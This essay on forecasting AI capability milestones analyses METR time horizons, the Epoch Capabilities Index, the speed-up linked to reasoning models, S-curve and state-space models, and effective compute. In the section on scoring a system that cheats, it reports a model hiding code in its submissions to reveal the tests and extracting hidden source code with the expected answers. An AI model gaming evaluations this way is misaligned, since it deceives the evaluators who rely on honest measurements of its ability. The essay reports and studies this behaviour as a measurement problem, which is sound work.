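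The two laws are hard to tell apart even when production fluctuates. If Wright's law is right, costs should fall faster after years of heavy production, but a single good or bad year hardly changes cumulative production, which has built up over decades. If production grows by 10% a year and its growth rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, Lafond and colleagues' formula gives a standard deviation of only about 2 points for the growth of cumulative production. AI forecasters have the same difficulty separating the effects of compute and algorithms, which have advanced together.

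Lafond and colleagues repeated the hindcasts with both laws on 51 technologies. The errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Wright's law did only slightly better, even with the unfair advantage of using the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have to predict. An earlier study by Alberth had found Wright's law far better, but a larger comparison by Nagy and others had found the two about equal. For solar, the two laws gave almost identical forecasts as long as production kept growing at its past rate.

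That rate may not last. Dardour and colleagues report that the world installed 511 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, only 4% more than in 2024, bringing the total to 2,393 gigawatts. If installed capacity stands in for cumulative production and yearly additions stay at 511 gigawatts, the next doubling will take 4.7 years, compared with 2.2 years at the historical growth rate. A time trend at the rate Lafond and colleagues estimated halves the price in about 6 years, but under Wright's law, halving the price requires 6.2 times as much cumulative production, which would take 24 years at that pace.

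The choice between the laws also matters for policy. If production causes costs to fall, governments can make prices reach a threshold sooner by subsidising solar power. But cheaper modules also attract more buyers, so falling costs may cause some of the growth in production. Lafond and colleagues stress that the causal link between cost and production is not well established, although the correlation is.

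A long period of constant additions would help to show which law is right, but slowly. After ten years, the two forecasts of the log price would differ by 0.78, while ten independent shocks of the size seen in solar prices have a combined standard deviation of 0.47. The gap would be only about 1.6 standard deviations, so a decade of data might not be enough.

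## When AI systems can do month-long software tasks

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours (2,000 hours a year divided by twelve). In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR puts at about 12 hours, so the horizon still had to grow about 14-fold to reach one work-month. As with solar prices, a forecaster can extend the past trend until it reaches the threshold. But METR estimated the 12-hour figure from about a thousand passes and failures on tasks no longer than 30 hours.

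### From passes and failures to a time horizon

The method comes from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The version METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check nearly every answer. To find out how long each task takes people, METR pays skilled professionals to do it as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 2 hours and another needs 8, the task counts as 4 hours long. METR has no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for each of those.

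These professionals have never seen the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires or freelancers, so someone who already knows the code would usually be faster. A task also has to be one connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand one-hour tasks, not as a single 1,000-hour task.

The AI system attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

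$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here p is the probability that the system completes a task that takes people time t. For each system, METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, roughly the values for Opus 4.6, the curve gives a success rate of 82% on one-hour tasks and 17% on month-long tasks. METR had no month-long tasks on which to check the second figure.

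METR groups tasks that are close variants of each other into families and gives tasks in larger families less weight. A task in a family of nine counts a third as much as a task on its own. To estimate the uncertainty, METR randomly resamples families, tasks and attempts many times and refits the curve each time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data file, lists a 95% interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Opus 4.6.

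The 12 hours describe how difficult a task the system can do, not how long it works. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR (2026), a note on the method's limits, lists confusing difficulty with working time among the common misreadings. In the same note, one of the original paper's main authors says that many people overstate how precise the horizons are.

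### The date of a 167-hour horizon

METR plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. If T₂ is the doubling time, a system with horizon h reaches a threshold H after

$$T = T_2 \log_2\frac{H}{h}$$

From 12 hours to 167 hours is 3.8 doublings. How long they take depends on where the trend line starts, and in January 2026 METR published three doubling times for three starting years. Counting from early February 2026, they give these dates:

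| Trend since | Doubling time | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 6 hours | Starting from 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | September 2028 | August 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | October 2027 | February 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | April 2027 | October 2026 |

Halving or doubling the starting value moves each date by one doubling time, which is three to six and a half months. The choice of slope moves the date by 13 months. Even for the trend since 2023 alone, the 95% interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which puts the crossing anywhere from March to October 2027.

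A starting value of 6 hours is quite plausible. Two of Opus 4.6's competitors from February and March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, have horizons of 6.4 and 5.7 hours, so part of Opus 4.6's lead may be luck on the test. But an early version of Anthropic's next system, Claude Mythos Preview, reached 17.4 hours in April, close to the roughly 16.5 hours that the 131-day trend would give from a 12-hour start.

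The three slopes predate METR's correction of 3 March 2026, but the 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 includes it. The old fitting procedure penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow and so raised the 50% horizons of the strongest systems. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. This should have lengthened the doubling time slightly, but Metavert gives METR's corrected doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, almost the same as before. The newer figure also includes more recent systems, which may have offset the correction.

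All these dates assume that growth stays exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits METR's data from before Opus 4.6 with an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off. If each doubling were instead quicker than the last, the dates would be earlier.

Faisal reports that METR's November 2026 update put the horizon at about 40 hours, a working week. With an 89-day doubling time, the horizon would have grown from 12 hours to about 60 by early September and to over 110 by late November. A January 2027 crossing therefore looks too early, although the comparison is rough because Kinniment and colleagues changed the tasks for this update. Getting from 40 hours to month-long tasks takes another 2.1 doublings, or a little over seven months at the update's doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. The crossing would then come between April and July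 2027, depending on whether the best system dates from September or November.

### Errors in the starting level

*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) tests how much the horizons depend on choices in the analysis. Alexander Barry, who wrote the note, focused on Opus 4.6 because it was closest to the limit of what the tasks could measure.

Barry changed the system's record so that it passed every attempt on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, and this better record lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve allows almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few careless mistakes there make the fitted curve shallower, and it reaches 50% at a longer task length. There are so few long tasks that they do little to correct this. Barry also tried several other curves, some of which tolerate occasional mistakes on easy tasks, and the reasonable ones lowered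 recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

A few tasks can also change the result substantially. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, five machine-learning research tasks on which this system does especially well. Training on the public tasks could also have produced this drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry suspects the drop is mainly noise from the small number of tasks.

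The human times are uncertain too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts by people are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. The uncertainty is greatest for long tasks, because METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. Tasks whose lengths were overestimated are more likely to end up among the longest, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels, and an AI system that completes them gets too much credit.

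To estimate the size of this effect, Barry added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gives 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6, or 5 hours 20 minutes if the public tasks are also excluded. He stresses that the estimate is very uncertain and that the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. But even the lower figure is only 1.2 doublings below 12 hours, which at 131 days per doubling delays the crossing from June to November 2027.

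ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty in the human times affects the doubling times, which changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less stable. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, also about 1.2 doublings. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, which partly offsets Barry's corrections.

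ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that would change the slope. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, its times for those tasks are shorter than an average professional would need. Horizons would then have grown faster than METR's figures show, and a work-month horizon would be closer than it seems.

### How to score a system that cheats

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended mostly on how it treated cheating. In one task the system hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public system it had tested with the same setup, and calculated the horizon in three ways:

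| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 167-hour horizon at 131 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | November 2027 |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | December 2026 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – | Already reached |

The second interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three horizons robust. It concluded from the system's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading systems, which makes the highest figure hard to believe. The standard rule could still be too strict, because a system that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

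Cheating can also make the trend look steeper than it is. If newer systems cheat more and evaluators miss some of it, those systems' measured horizons will be too high by a growing factor. Metavert reports that, earlier in 2026, METR reviewed apparent successes on tasks longer than 8 hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

### Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

A time horizon is only useful if the time a task takes people is a good guide to its difficulty for AI. METR's curve assumes that each doubling in length adds the same amount of difficulty. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, dropped that assumption and reanalysed METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their simpler model is

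$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

where α is the ability of an AI system and f converts human time into difficulty. METR's approach makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline instead, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, which can bend but never fall. All 26 systems share the same f and β. METR had tried splines too, but fitted a separate one to each system, and these did not beat a logistic curve with a shared slope. In a fuller version of the model, each task also has its own difficulty, which can be above or below f, and tasks from the same family tend to deviate in the same direction.

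The fitted curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a half-hour task in METR's collection is barely harder for AI than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

To check that the spline was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Both of their models did better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from the GPT-4 era. The three curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the analysis gives no reason to change the 12-hour starting value. But it casts some doubt on the early part of the trend,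 when systems were passing through the flat stretch.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their ability scores, α, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's line may therefore be a good measure of general software ability, even where it measures human time poorly. To forecast when AI systems will reach a work-month, however, a forecaster has to convert future ability back into hours, which requires knowing f at 167 hours.

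The old tasks stop at 30 hours, so they can't show how quickly difficulty rises with length beyond that. Nguyen and Fithian warn that it could rise unusually slowly or quickly for longer tasks, and that a model which assumes a straight line would not detect the change. If difficulty keeps rising with length at the same rate, going from 30 to 167 hours takes 2.5 doublings, or about 11 months at 131 days each. If ability improves at the same pace but difficulty rises half as fast, it takes 5 months, and if difficulty rises twice as fast, 21 months. The longer tasks in METR's November update could show which of these is closest, provided that METR has enough of them and reliable measurements of how long each takes humans.

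Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated attempts at a task provide much less information than METR assumes when fitting its curve. If attempts were independent, all of an AI system's attempts at a task should have the same result in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%. The difference is largest near the horizon. Six independent attempts with a 50% chance of success each would all have the same result only 3% of the time, but GPT-5 passed every attempt at a third of the tasks about as long as its horizon and failed every attempt at another third.

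A seventh or eighth attempt at the same task therefore adds little, and only more tasks would make the estimate much more precise. For the same reason, a system with a work-month horizon would probably complete some month-long tasks every time and fail others every time, so running it again after a failure would often not help.

### Raising the success rate to 80%

Few employers would give a month-long project to someone who fails half the time. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which it reads off the same curve:

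$$h_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A shallower curve makes the gap larger, and with β at 0.6 it is a factor of 10. Metavert lists both horizons for recent systems:

| System | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
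| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

The systems rank differently depending on the success rate used. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. Careless mistakes on easy tasks, the errors that Barry examined, raise the estimated 50% horizon and lower the estimated 80% one, so the true gap between the two horizons is probably smaller than the gap in the table.

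METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so requiring the higher success rate delays the crossing by a fairly steady amount. If horizons grow from Mythos Preview's level at METR's corrected doubling time of 129 days, the 50% horizon reaches a work-month in June 2027 and the 80% horizon in April 2028. METR does not estimate a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and could be dominated by a few faulty ones.

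The early version of Mythos Preview is also the last system that can be placed reliably on the old scale, and only barely. METR (2026) described the tasks as nearly saturated in its progress report for February, and in May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

Evidence from real work suggests a later date. Naam reports that the length of task AI could complete at 80% success in OpenAI's own research grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. With a doubling time of four months, it should have roughly doubled. Four months is too short to establish a trend, but if growth on real work stayed slower, the gap between benchmark tasks and real work would keep widening, and adding a fixed delay to the benchmark forecast would not correct for it.

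The November update may explain part of the difference. METR added tasks that depend on judgement and that no program can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI on coding problems by rewarding correct answers. This is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as it is when choosing a research direction. A month of real software work usually includes some decisions like this.

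## Whether AI progress sped up in 2024, and what drove it

METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024, but they are measured on a single set of mostly software tasks. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks, has also risen faster since 2024, by about 15 points a year compared with 8 before. Whether a forecaster should extend the faster rate depends on how strong the evidence for the speedup is and whether its cause will last.

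### How the index is built

A benchmark score reflects both the ability of the model and the difficulty of the benchmark, so 20% on a hard benchmark may show more ability than 80% on an easy one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, estimates both at once with the equation

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

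C is the ability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α determines how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty is predicted to score 50% on it. The fitting procedure adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which cover less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

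Two maths benchmarks show how the method handles missing scores. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini at 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a school competition, and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, these scores put the model 1.27 units above the difficulty of the first and 1.45 below that of the second, so FrontierMath is 2.72 units harder. The smaller GPT-5 nano scores 8% on FrontierMath, which puts it 0.99 units below GPT-5 mini. The equation then predicts that GPT-5 nano would score about 57% on OTIS Mock AIME, even if it had never taken that test. Models with no test in common can be compared in the same way, through chains of overlapping benchmarks.

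The equation doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit. For example, adding the same number to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The ECI calculation doesn't use release dates, so the roughly straight line that the best scores follow over time isn't built into the method. But reading that line as steady progress assumes that every point represents the same amount of progress. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increment as the step from 85 to 100. If the same amount of progress earned more points in the upper part of the scale, steady progress would look like an acceleration.

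A single number also doesn't show which skills a model specialises in. Claude models do better than the equation predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The index can therefore rise because developers concentrate on the skills that most of its benchmarks test.

### Testing for a break

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, tried 5,000 dates for the break, and kept the date that gave the smallest errors. To estimate the uncertainty, it resampled the data and refitted the lines many times.

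| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared the two fits using AIC and BIC, standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. AIC favoured two lines by a factor of 13.5, and BIC, which has the heavier penalty, favoured them by a factor of 5.7. Two lines also scored better on AIC in 90% of the resampled datasets and on BIC in about 80%.

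These criteria do not fully correct for choosing the best of 5,000 dates. Foster and Rahmstorf made that correction for temperature by simulating series without a break, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* contains a similar simulation. Its detector fits two lines and raises an alarm if the later slope is at least twice the earlier one. On simulated data, it usually detected a real doubling within two to three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38% of the series without acceleration. On the real scores, the ratio was 1.95, so it raised no alarm.

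The break in the ECI is therefore only moderate evidence on its own. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) makes a stronger case, because it tests predictions and uses four measures: the ECI, METR's horizons, an index of maths tests, and an index from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early data for each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test.

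On the first three measures, accelerating curves predicted better than a single straight line. The result did not depend on how Epoch AI prepared the data. One version interpolated daily values between records, because more frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is.

The straight line did best on WeirdML V2. That benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, a setting developers have not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before the supposed change, so a change could easily have gone undetected. The three measures that sped up consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

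METR's horizons also help address the objection about the ECI's scale, because they are measured in human working time. Epoch AI found that their growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis suggests that the true change was larger, because METR's chart exaggerates progress between 2 and 30 minutes, and the best systems passed 30 minutes around the end of 2024.

### Reasoning models as the likely cause

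Separate lines for reasoning models and for all other models gave the best predictions across the three measures. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 among the others.

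The best estimate for the break is April 2024, five months before those releases, and the 90% interval also ends before them, in August. This is probably because the two-line fit does not allow jumps, so it can only approximate one with an earlier bend. On Epoch AI's separate lines, reasoning models started about 4.7 points above the others, or roughly nine months of progress at the old rate. The reasoning line rises 14.2 points per year and the other 6.4, so extending the reasoning line backwards makes them cross 4.7 / (14.2 − 6.4) = 0.6 years before September, in February 2024. A sudden change in September would therefore look much like a bend in the spring.

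The shift to reasoning models combined three changes within a few months: developers used more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers; they spent more computation on each answer; and models began to write out their reasoning. Because these changes came so close together, Epoch AI cannot separate their effects, much as regression cannot separate the effects of aerosols from those of greenhouse gases. Epoch AI also counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the slope for reasoning models includes the effect of anything else that has sped up progress since then.

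The separate causes matter to a forecast because they can run out at different times. More computation per answer raises the cost of every answer, so budgets limit it. Reinforcement learning needs a supply of problems with checkable answers that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model. A forecaster who extends the rate of 14 points a year assumes that neither limit will slow progress soon, or that another source of progress will make up for it.

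### When the index reaches 180

So far the faster trend has continued. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, which it fitted to records up to June, gives 165.3 for the day GPT-6 Astra came out, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8.

Suppose the threshold is 180, an arbitrary score 13 points above GPT-6 Astra. Counting from early September 2026, the dates are:

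| Rate | Basis | Time to gain 13 points | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 points a year | GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 9.8 months | June 2027 |
| 14 points a year | All reasoning models | 11.1 months | August 2027 |
| 8 points a year | Before April 2024 | 19.5 months | April 2028 |

Scores for recent models have 90% intervals of about 3 points either way, and at 14 points a year, a 3-point error moves the forecast crossing date by two and a half months. A forecaster who starts from the trend line instead of GPT-6 Astra's score gets September 2027. A return to the old rate would delay the crossing by more than eight months.

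It is hard to say what a model with a score of 180 could do. The paper behind the ECI gives a rough conversion into METR's time horizon, in minutes:

$$h = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

The ability C is on the paper's own scale, where one unit is about 24 ECI points. On the ECI, each doubling of the horizon takes about 4.5 points. The horizon therefore doubles every 6.5 months at 8.3 points a year and every 3.8 months at 14 points a year, which is close to the 3.6 months in METR's November 2026 update. A horizon of one work-month (167 hours) corresponds to a score of about 176, which the index would reach in the spring of 2027. METR's update implies a date between April and July, which agrees fairly well, though the conversion comes from systems with horizons of no more than a few hours.

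The index is less informative about real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two newer models in the title, which now top the ECI.

### Progress as a stack of S-curves

If reasoning models caused the speed-up, the gains may level off once developers have exhausted the new technique. Ge and colleagues turned this idea into a model in February 2026. They describe the time horizon h of a system released on date d as a product of base ability, b, and reasoning ability, r:

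$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\, k\, r(d)\big)$$

$$b(d)=\sigma(\delta_1 d+\delta_2), \qquad r(d)=\sigma(\theta_1 d+\theta_2)$$

Here k is 1 for reasoning models and 0 for others, and the Greek letters other than σ are constants to estimate. Both abilities follow the S-shaped curve σ. Each grows almost exponentially at first, reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, and then levels off. Base ability is what a model gains from more data and larger size. The formula multiplies the two abilities because reasoning is of little use without a good base model.

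Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler version, a product of any number of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point. Its growth then slows each time a component levels off, and after the last inflection point it stays close to its ceiling. With two components that grow at the same rate, the doubling time doubles when the first levels off, and growth stops when the second does.

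The theorem shows how several technologies together can keep growth going for a long time, but it does not explain what happened in 2024. In the simpler version, the percentage growth rate can only fall, but the measured rate rose. The full equation can produce a speed-up because it has reasoning add to the base as soon as k becomes 1.

They fitted the curves to METR's data for 15 leading systems, the latest from November 2025. A single S-curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2025, so by that reckoning horizons were already more than halfway to their ceiling. In the two-part model, base ability has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning ability on 6 June 2026. Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their mean squared error:

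| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both splines | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 |

The ranking is less informative than it looks because the errors are measured in raw time instead of logarithms. A 20% error is 32 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of 162 minutes, but about one minute for GPT-4, which has a horizon of 5.4 minutes. Squaring the errors makes the newer system count roughly 900 times as much, so the single S-curve mainly describes the last few systems. METR's exponential minimises errors in the logarithm, so it was not designed to do well on this measure.

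The product of two exponentials in the last row can match METR's single exponential almost exactly if its reasoning term is negligible, yet its error is eight times as large. Ge and colleagues fitted it to passes and failures on individual tasks, so the difference must come largely from the fitting method, not the shape of the curve. They acknowledge that the comparison is not fair, that they measured every error on the same data they used for the fit, and that their own curves have more parameters.

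Later systems provide a better test, and they show that the single S-curve was wrong. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which for this curve is early June 2025. The best horizons were then about 100 minutes, between o3's 91 in April and Grok 4's 110 in July, so the curve implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes, or 3.4 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last system in the dataset, with a horizon of 289 minutes, though its interval of 109 to 1,225 minutes still included the ceiling. METR's estimates then reached 12 hours in February 2026 and 17 in April. METR had changed its tasks by then, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising the ceiling by 55% only brings it to 5.3 hours.

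The two-part model does only slightly better. It agrees with METR's exponential until July 2026, when a seven-month doubling time, starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, gives a horizon of about 5.6 hours. In the model, reasoning is then just past its inflection point and base ability is nearly flat, so the horizon could at most roughly double again, to about 11 hours. The horizon in METR's November update is about 40 hours.

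This does not refute the general idea, because a new technique may have added another S-curve. Ge and colleagues say that progress will level off only if breakthroughs stop, and that they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. But if their model can add an S-curve whenever growth continues, it can't predict when progress will level off.

No curve can reveal a ceiling early. An S-curve falls below the exponential it began as by exactly the share of the ceiling it has reached, because

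$$\frac{\sigma(x)}{e^x} = 1-\sigma(x)$$

When systems reach 10% of the ceiling, the shortfall is 10%. METR's intervals for single systems often extend a factor of two in either direction, so the shortfall would be hard to see until the systems were a good part of the way to the ceiling.

### Letting the slope drift

A break at one date and a stack of S-curves both require the forecaster to choose the shape of the trend in advance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* comes with the caveat that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break. A state-space model allows for this by treating the level and the slope as hidden quantities that can both change at every step. The simplest version is

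$$y_t = \ell_t + \varepsilon_t$$

$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + s_{t-1} + \eta_t$$

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + \zeta_t$$

The recorded score y is the true level ℓ plus a temporary fluctuation or measurement error, ε. The level rises each step by the slope s and a lasting shock, η. The slope can also change by a small amount, ζ. If η and ζ are always zero, the model is a straight line with noise around it. If ε and ζ are always zero, the model is the random walk with drift that Farmer and Lafond used for solar prices.

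With each new observation, a procedure called the Kalman filter updates both hidden quantities:

1. Add the slope to the level to predict the next score.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual score. The difference is the surprise.
3. Move the level by a fraction of the surprise, and the slope by a smaller fraction.

If the ECI is modeled in quarterly steps, with a level of 162 in June 2026 and a slope of 3.5 points a quarter, the prediction for September is 165.5. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, which is 1.5 points higher. If half of that difference is added to the level and a tenth to the slope, the new level is 166.25 and the slope rises from 3.5 to 3.65 points a quarter, or from 14 to 14.6 points a year. The index would then reach 180 in August 2027. One good score hardly changes the slope, but if the next three also exceeded their predictions by 1.5 points, it would rise to 16.4 points a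 year.

The fractions depend on how large the three kinds of noise are. The filter should react more strongly to each surprise if the slope changes often, and less strongly if measurement error is large. A long data series is enough to estimate these sizes, but the ECI has had only 13 or 14 records since the first reasoning models, so a forecaster largely has to assume how changeable the slope is.

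That assumption matters most for long forecasts. Making a forecast four times as long multiplies the error from a misjudged but constant slope by four. If the slope keeps drifting, the resulting error grows about eightfold, because each change in the slope affects every later level.

### Why the latest slope is the least certain

A forecast depends on the slope at the end of the record, where an analyst has only earlier readings to estimate it from. In the middle of the record, the analyst can also use later readings, which makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the readings are quarterly, fluctuate independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, and are useful only within a year of the date in question. In the middle there are nine such readings, which give the slope a standard error of 0.5 points a year. At the end there are five, and the standard error is 1.3 points a year.

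Extrapolating from only the latest stretch of ECI records can be misleading. Between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 Pro in October, the best score rose at only 6.8 points a year. Extending that rate would have put a score of 180 in early 2030. Between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the rate was 21 points a year, which would put the same score in March 2027. Yet all the records from September 2024 up to Claude Fable 5 lie within about two points of a straight line that rises 14 points a year.

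Economists have studied the same problem in the output gap, the difference between a country's actual output and its trend. Central banks use it to judge whether an economy is overheating, so they need the figure for the current quarter. Orphanides and van Norden (2002), in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, compared estimates made at the time with later ones for the same dates. The revisions were about as large as the gap, and they tended to persist. Most of the revision came from the trend, which analysts could estimate much better once they had data from later quarters. Statistical offices had also revised the output data, but this contributed less.

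The ECI shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI re-estimates all scores when new results arrive, and GPT-5.2 overtook Gemini 3 Pro between the December 2025 and September 2026 editions. Epoch AI also added GPT-5.2 Pro, which raised the best score at the end of 2025 from 154.0 to 155.1. That 1.1-point increase equals about four weeks of progress, whereas the two six-month slopes give dates nearly three years apart.

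METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved almost twice as fast since October 2025 also covers the most recent part of the data. It could change considerably in either direction as more data come in, even if METR made no mistake.

*Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* argues that a forecast can be useful even when its central value is wrong, provided the outcome falls within the range it gave. Epoch AI's interval passed that test with GPT-6 Astra, but the test was easy to pass because the interval was almost 9 points wide, equivalent to more than seven months of progress. For 1 January 2027, Epoch AI's line gives 170, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176.

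## How compute and algorithms set the date of a milestone

Researchers most often name training compute and algorithmic progress as the slow drivers of AI capability. Algorithmic progress is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year. Compute may not keep growing at its recent pace, because every increase takes more chips, electricity and money. How long a slowdown would delay a milestone depends on how much of past progress came from compute.

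### Effective compute

Researchers combine the two drivers into effective compute, which is training compute F multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. A developer whose algorithms are twice as efficient gets the same result as one with twice the compute. Capability C rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute:

$$C = k\ln(AF) + c = k\ln A + k\ln F + c$$

Here c is a constant, and k measures how strongly capability responds to effective compute. If compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold and capability rises by k ln 15, or 2.7k.

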